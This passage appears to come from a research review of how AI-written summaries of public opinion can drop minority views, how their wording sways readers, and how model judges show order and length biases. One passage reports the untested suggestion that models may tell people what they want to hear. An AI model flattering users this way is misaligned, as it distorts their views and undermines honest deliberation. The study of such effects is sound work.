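To test whether a summary is stable, researchers need a fixed set of opinions and a list of the positions they contain, compiled by people who have read every opinion. Each position should include the reason for it, if one is given, since "ban it because it is unsafe" and "ban it because it is unfair" can lead to different policies.

The model then summarises the same input perhaps 20 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines its random choices of words. The variation among these summaries is the noise floor. Next, the researchers change the order of the opinions, their phrasing, the instruction or the model, one at a time. Coders who don't know which condition produced which summary mark the positions each summary includes.

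The simplest measure of overlap between two summaries is the number of positions that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If each summary contains six positions and five appear in both, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. The invented results below concern one minority objection and compare each set of 20 summaries with the summaries of the unchanged input.

| What changes | Average overlap | Summaries that include the objection |
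|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 0.88 | 17 of 20 |
| Objectors' opinions move from the top of the list to the bottom | 0.85 | 9 of 20 |
| Instruction reworded | 0.70 | 16 of 20 |

Moving the objectors to the bottom of the list nearly halves their chance of being mentioned in the summary. Overlap between the summaries hardly reflects this change, because most positions appear either way. Rewording the instruction changes much more of the summary but has almost no effect on whether the objection appears. Researchers should therefore report coverage separately for each minority position, along with how often the summary gives a different majority view.

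Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. To test whether phrasing affects the summary, a researcher could rewrite a few opinions in plainer or more polished language, check with the people who wrote them that the meaning is unchanged, and see whether those opinions gain or lose influence.

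For a larger group of 1,000 residents, the same paper suggests dividing them into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. A view held by 5% of residents would be missing from about 60 of the tables, since 0.95¹⁰ is roughly 0.6. Whether that view reaches the final statement could depend on who sits together, so a stability test should also redraw the tables. Summarising everyone at once avoids this problem, but Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements, whose stability would mean little.

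### Which opinions go missing

The largest of these studies is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). It covers ten questions, including tipping, tariffs, refugees and compulsory vaccination in an epidemic. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

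The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how well a summary would satisfy the author of a given opinion. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models. The average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's scores improved as it was given more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

For each of two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for a question on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find the opinions most unusual in meaning. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower on representation than the rest, while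 groups chosen at random differed by 0.001.

The gaps are consistent, but most are small when converted to the original five-point rating scale. DeliberationJudge's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight rating points, because it had to cover both ratings of single summaries and comparisons between them. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and the largest gap, on tariffs, is about 0.6.

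They also come from a model's predictions, not from ratings by the people in the minority. DeliberationJudge may be less accurate for unusual opinions, since its training data included fewer of them, and the comparison with random groups can't rule that out. The true gap could also be larger, because imperfect models tend to predict ratings that are too close to the average. Asking the people who wrote the minority opinions to rate the summaries would show how large the gap really is.

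The two methods also found mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some people who felt they were in a minority held common views or were unsure. Some with unusual opinions agreed with the majority but gave an unexpected reason. One participant wrote that AI helped them ferment kombucha. Leaving this out of a summary does little harm, but leaving out the only argument against a policy is far more serious. Researchers should decide in advance which omissions matter, perhaps by asking whether knowing the missing opinion would give a decision-maker a reason to choose differently.

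The Habermas Machine did better on the measure used in its own paper. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numbers that reflect which side each was on, then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism. This suggests that showing people a draft and letting them object before it is published is an easy way to protect minority views. It may work less well in large groups, because 50 dissenters in a crowd of 1,000 are much easier to overlook than one in a group of five.

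Organisers could also publish several statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that divides a group of n people among k statements, each representing the n/k people who support it most. With 100 people and five statements, a united minority of 20 would have a good chance of getting its own statement, but a minority of five might get none.

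The same 2025 study of summaries looked for order effects by checking whether opinions near the top of the list were better represented than those further down. It found no consistent pattern for GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-30B with 500 or 1,000 opinions. This is mildly reassuring and suggests that Ma's result for three long articles may not extend to hundreds of short comments. But the analysis did not reshuffle the list, so it doesn't show whether a new order would have produced the same summary.

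### Using models to judge the summaries

Testing hundreds of summaries with human readers is expensive, so researchers often ask another model to judge them. But in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and people's ratings of the same summaries never exceeded 0.4 for any of the four qualities. The judge model DeliberationJudge had an average correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

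Part of this disagreement must come from noise in the human ratings. Only one person rated each combination of summary and opinion, so even a perfect judge could not reach a correlation of 1. DeliberationJudge also had the advantage of training on ratings for the same ten questions.

Its ability to rank summarisers is less certain. Its ranking of five models by how well they represented people had a correlation of 0.6 with the human ranking. Two unrelated rankings of five items would agree at least that well about 18% of the time.

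Language models that judge summaries show order effects too. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then swapped the order. Swapping changed the preferred summary in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Choosing at random would change it in 50%. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could change which position had the advantage.

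Length also mattered. The longer summary won 74% of the time when lengths varied freely, but 57% once Zarei and colleagues made the lengths nearly equal. Allowing ties and asking the judge to reflect on each criterion separately reduced the disagreement between orders by 44 to 65%. The study used news summaries and measured consistency, not agreement with people. Anyone using a model to judge summaries of opinions should at least run each comparison in both orders, allow ties and check a sample against human ratings.

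### Two accurate summaries, two levels of support

To test phrasing, the researcher holds the content fixed and varies the words. Suppose that 100 people have considered whether a bank's AI system should be able to delay a payment that looks like fraud until the customer confirms it. An organiser could report their views in either of these ways:

- **Summary A:** "Of 100 participants, 62 would allow the delay, because it protects people's savings. The other 38 would not, because adults should control their own money."
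- **Summary B:** "Of 100 participants, 38 would not allow the delay, because adults should control their own money. The other 62 would, because it protects people's savings."

Both summaries give the same numbers, positions and reasons, so their overlap is 1 and they cover the minority's views equally well. A researcher shows each summary to 1,000 randomly chosen members of the public and asks whether banks should adopt the policy.

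| | Summary A | Summary B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would adopt the policy | 58% | 49% | 9 points |

The difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the phrasing almost certainly matters. The evidence that it reverses the verdict is weaker, because Summary B's 49% has a margin of error of 3 points and true support among its readers could be slightly above half. If the organiser had counted the participants' votes instead, the result would have been 62% regardless of the summary.

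The full procedure has four steps:

1. Write several summaries from the same list of positions, and have independent readers confirm that each states the same positions, reasons and numbers.
2. Randomly assign one summary to each person. Test the people whose opinions went into it separately from the wider public, because the authors already know what they think.
3. Ask for a vote on the policy first, then ask how far people endorse the summary and how well it represents them. Someone can consider a summary fair and still oppose the policy.
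4. Ask what the summary reported. If readers of B remember a majority against the delay, they have misunderstood the facts. If they remember the numbers correctly, the order of the arguments is a likelier explanation.

Adding a group that votes without reading a summary would show whether A raises support, B lowers it, or both. The test also needs to measure how much ratings vary by chance. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, and excluded 31% of the participants in the evaluation data because their ratings were too inconsistent.

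In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements sway readers. They found no clear relationship between the share of statements that leaned towards the majority and how far people then moved that way. This is evidence against the simple explanation that people drift towards whatever they read most often. But the researchers did not assign slanted statements at random, and their measure recorded which side a statement took, so it could easily miss the difference between A and B, which report the same two sides.

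Phrasing may be harder to trace in newer systems. In *Habermolt* (2026), each user has an AI agent that can write candidate statements and ranks everyone's candidates on the user's behalf. If these agents respond to wording as strongly as models did in earlier experiments, the winning statement could depend on phrasing that no person judged.

### Do models influence people as deliberation does?

A model's words can change people's opinions without making those opinions worse. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using Deliberative Polls as a standard for judging such changes. They argue that if talking to a model moves people's opinions in the same direction as deliberating with other citizens does, that is some reason to consider the model's influence legitimate. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which opinions are correct.

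The researchers took 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls, on subjects including taxes, climate policy and how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate some of the proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.

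Across proposals, the average change of opinion correlated with that in the Deliberative Polls, both for political questions and for questions about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues found no such correlation in the control group, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak correlation would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

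In the Deliberative Polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale after deliberation, but it barely changed after the conversations with models. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

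Correlation is also a fairly loose measure of resemblance. Suppose that deliberation raises support for three proposals by 1, 2 and 3 points, while a model changes it by −2, −1 and 0. The correlation is perfect, even though the model lowers support for two proposals and leaves the third unchanged. A benchmark should therefore also report how often the direction matches, how large the differences are, and whether both processes lead to the same majority verdict.

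Even a close match to the benchmark would be only as good as the benchmark itself. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that organisers of Deliberative Polls have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, that results become outdated, and that a model might sometimes inform people better than a Deliberative Poll. They advise against training models to match the benchmark.

The most important limitation for framing is that both processes used the same questions. One proposal was that the United States should "dramatically accelerate the use of solar energy". If the word "dramatically" puts some people off, it could affect answers in the same way after a Deliberative Poll and after a chat, and the two sets of answers would still match.

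The experiment would be easy to extend. Researchers could give half the participants an equivalent rewording of each proposal and check whether the framing shift is smaller after a conversation about the proposal than after one about travel. They could also replace the conversation with a model-written summary of what a real assembly concluded, using two equally accurate but differently worded versions, to find out how much of the summary's influence comes from the assembly's views and how much from the model's wording.
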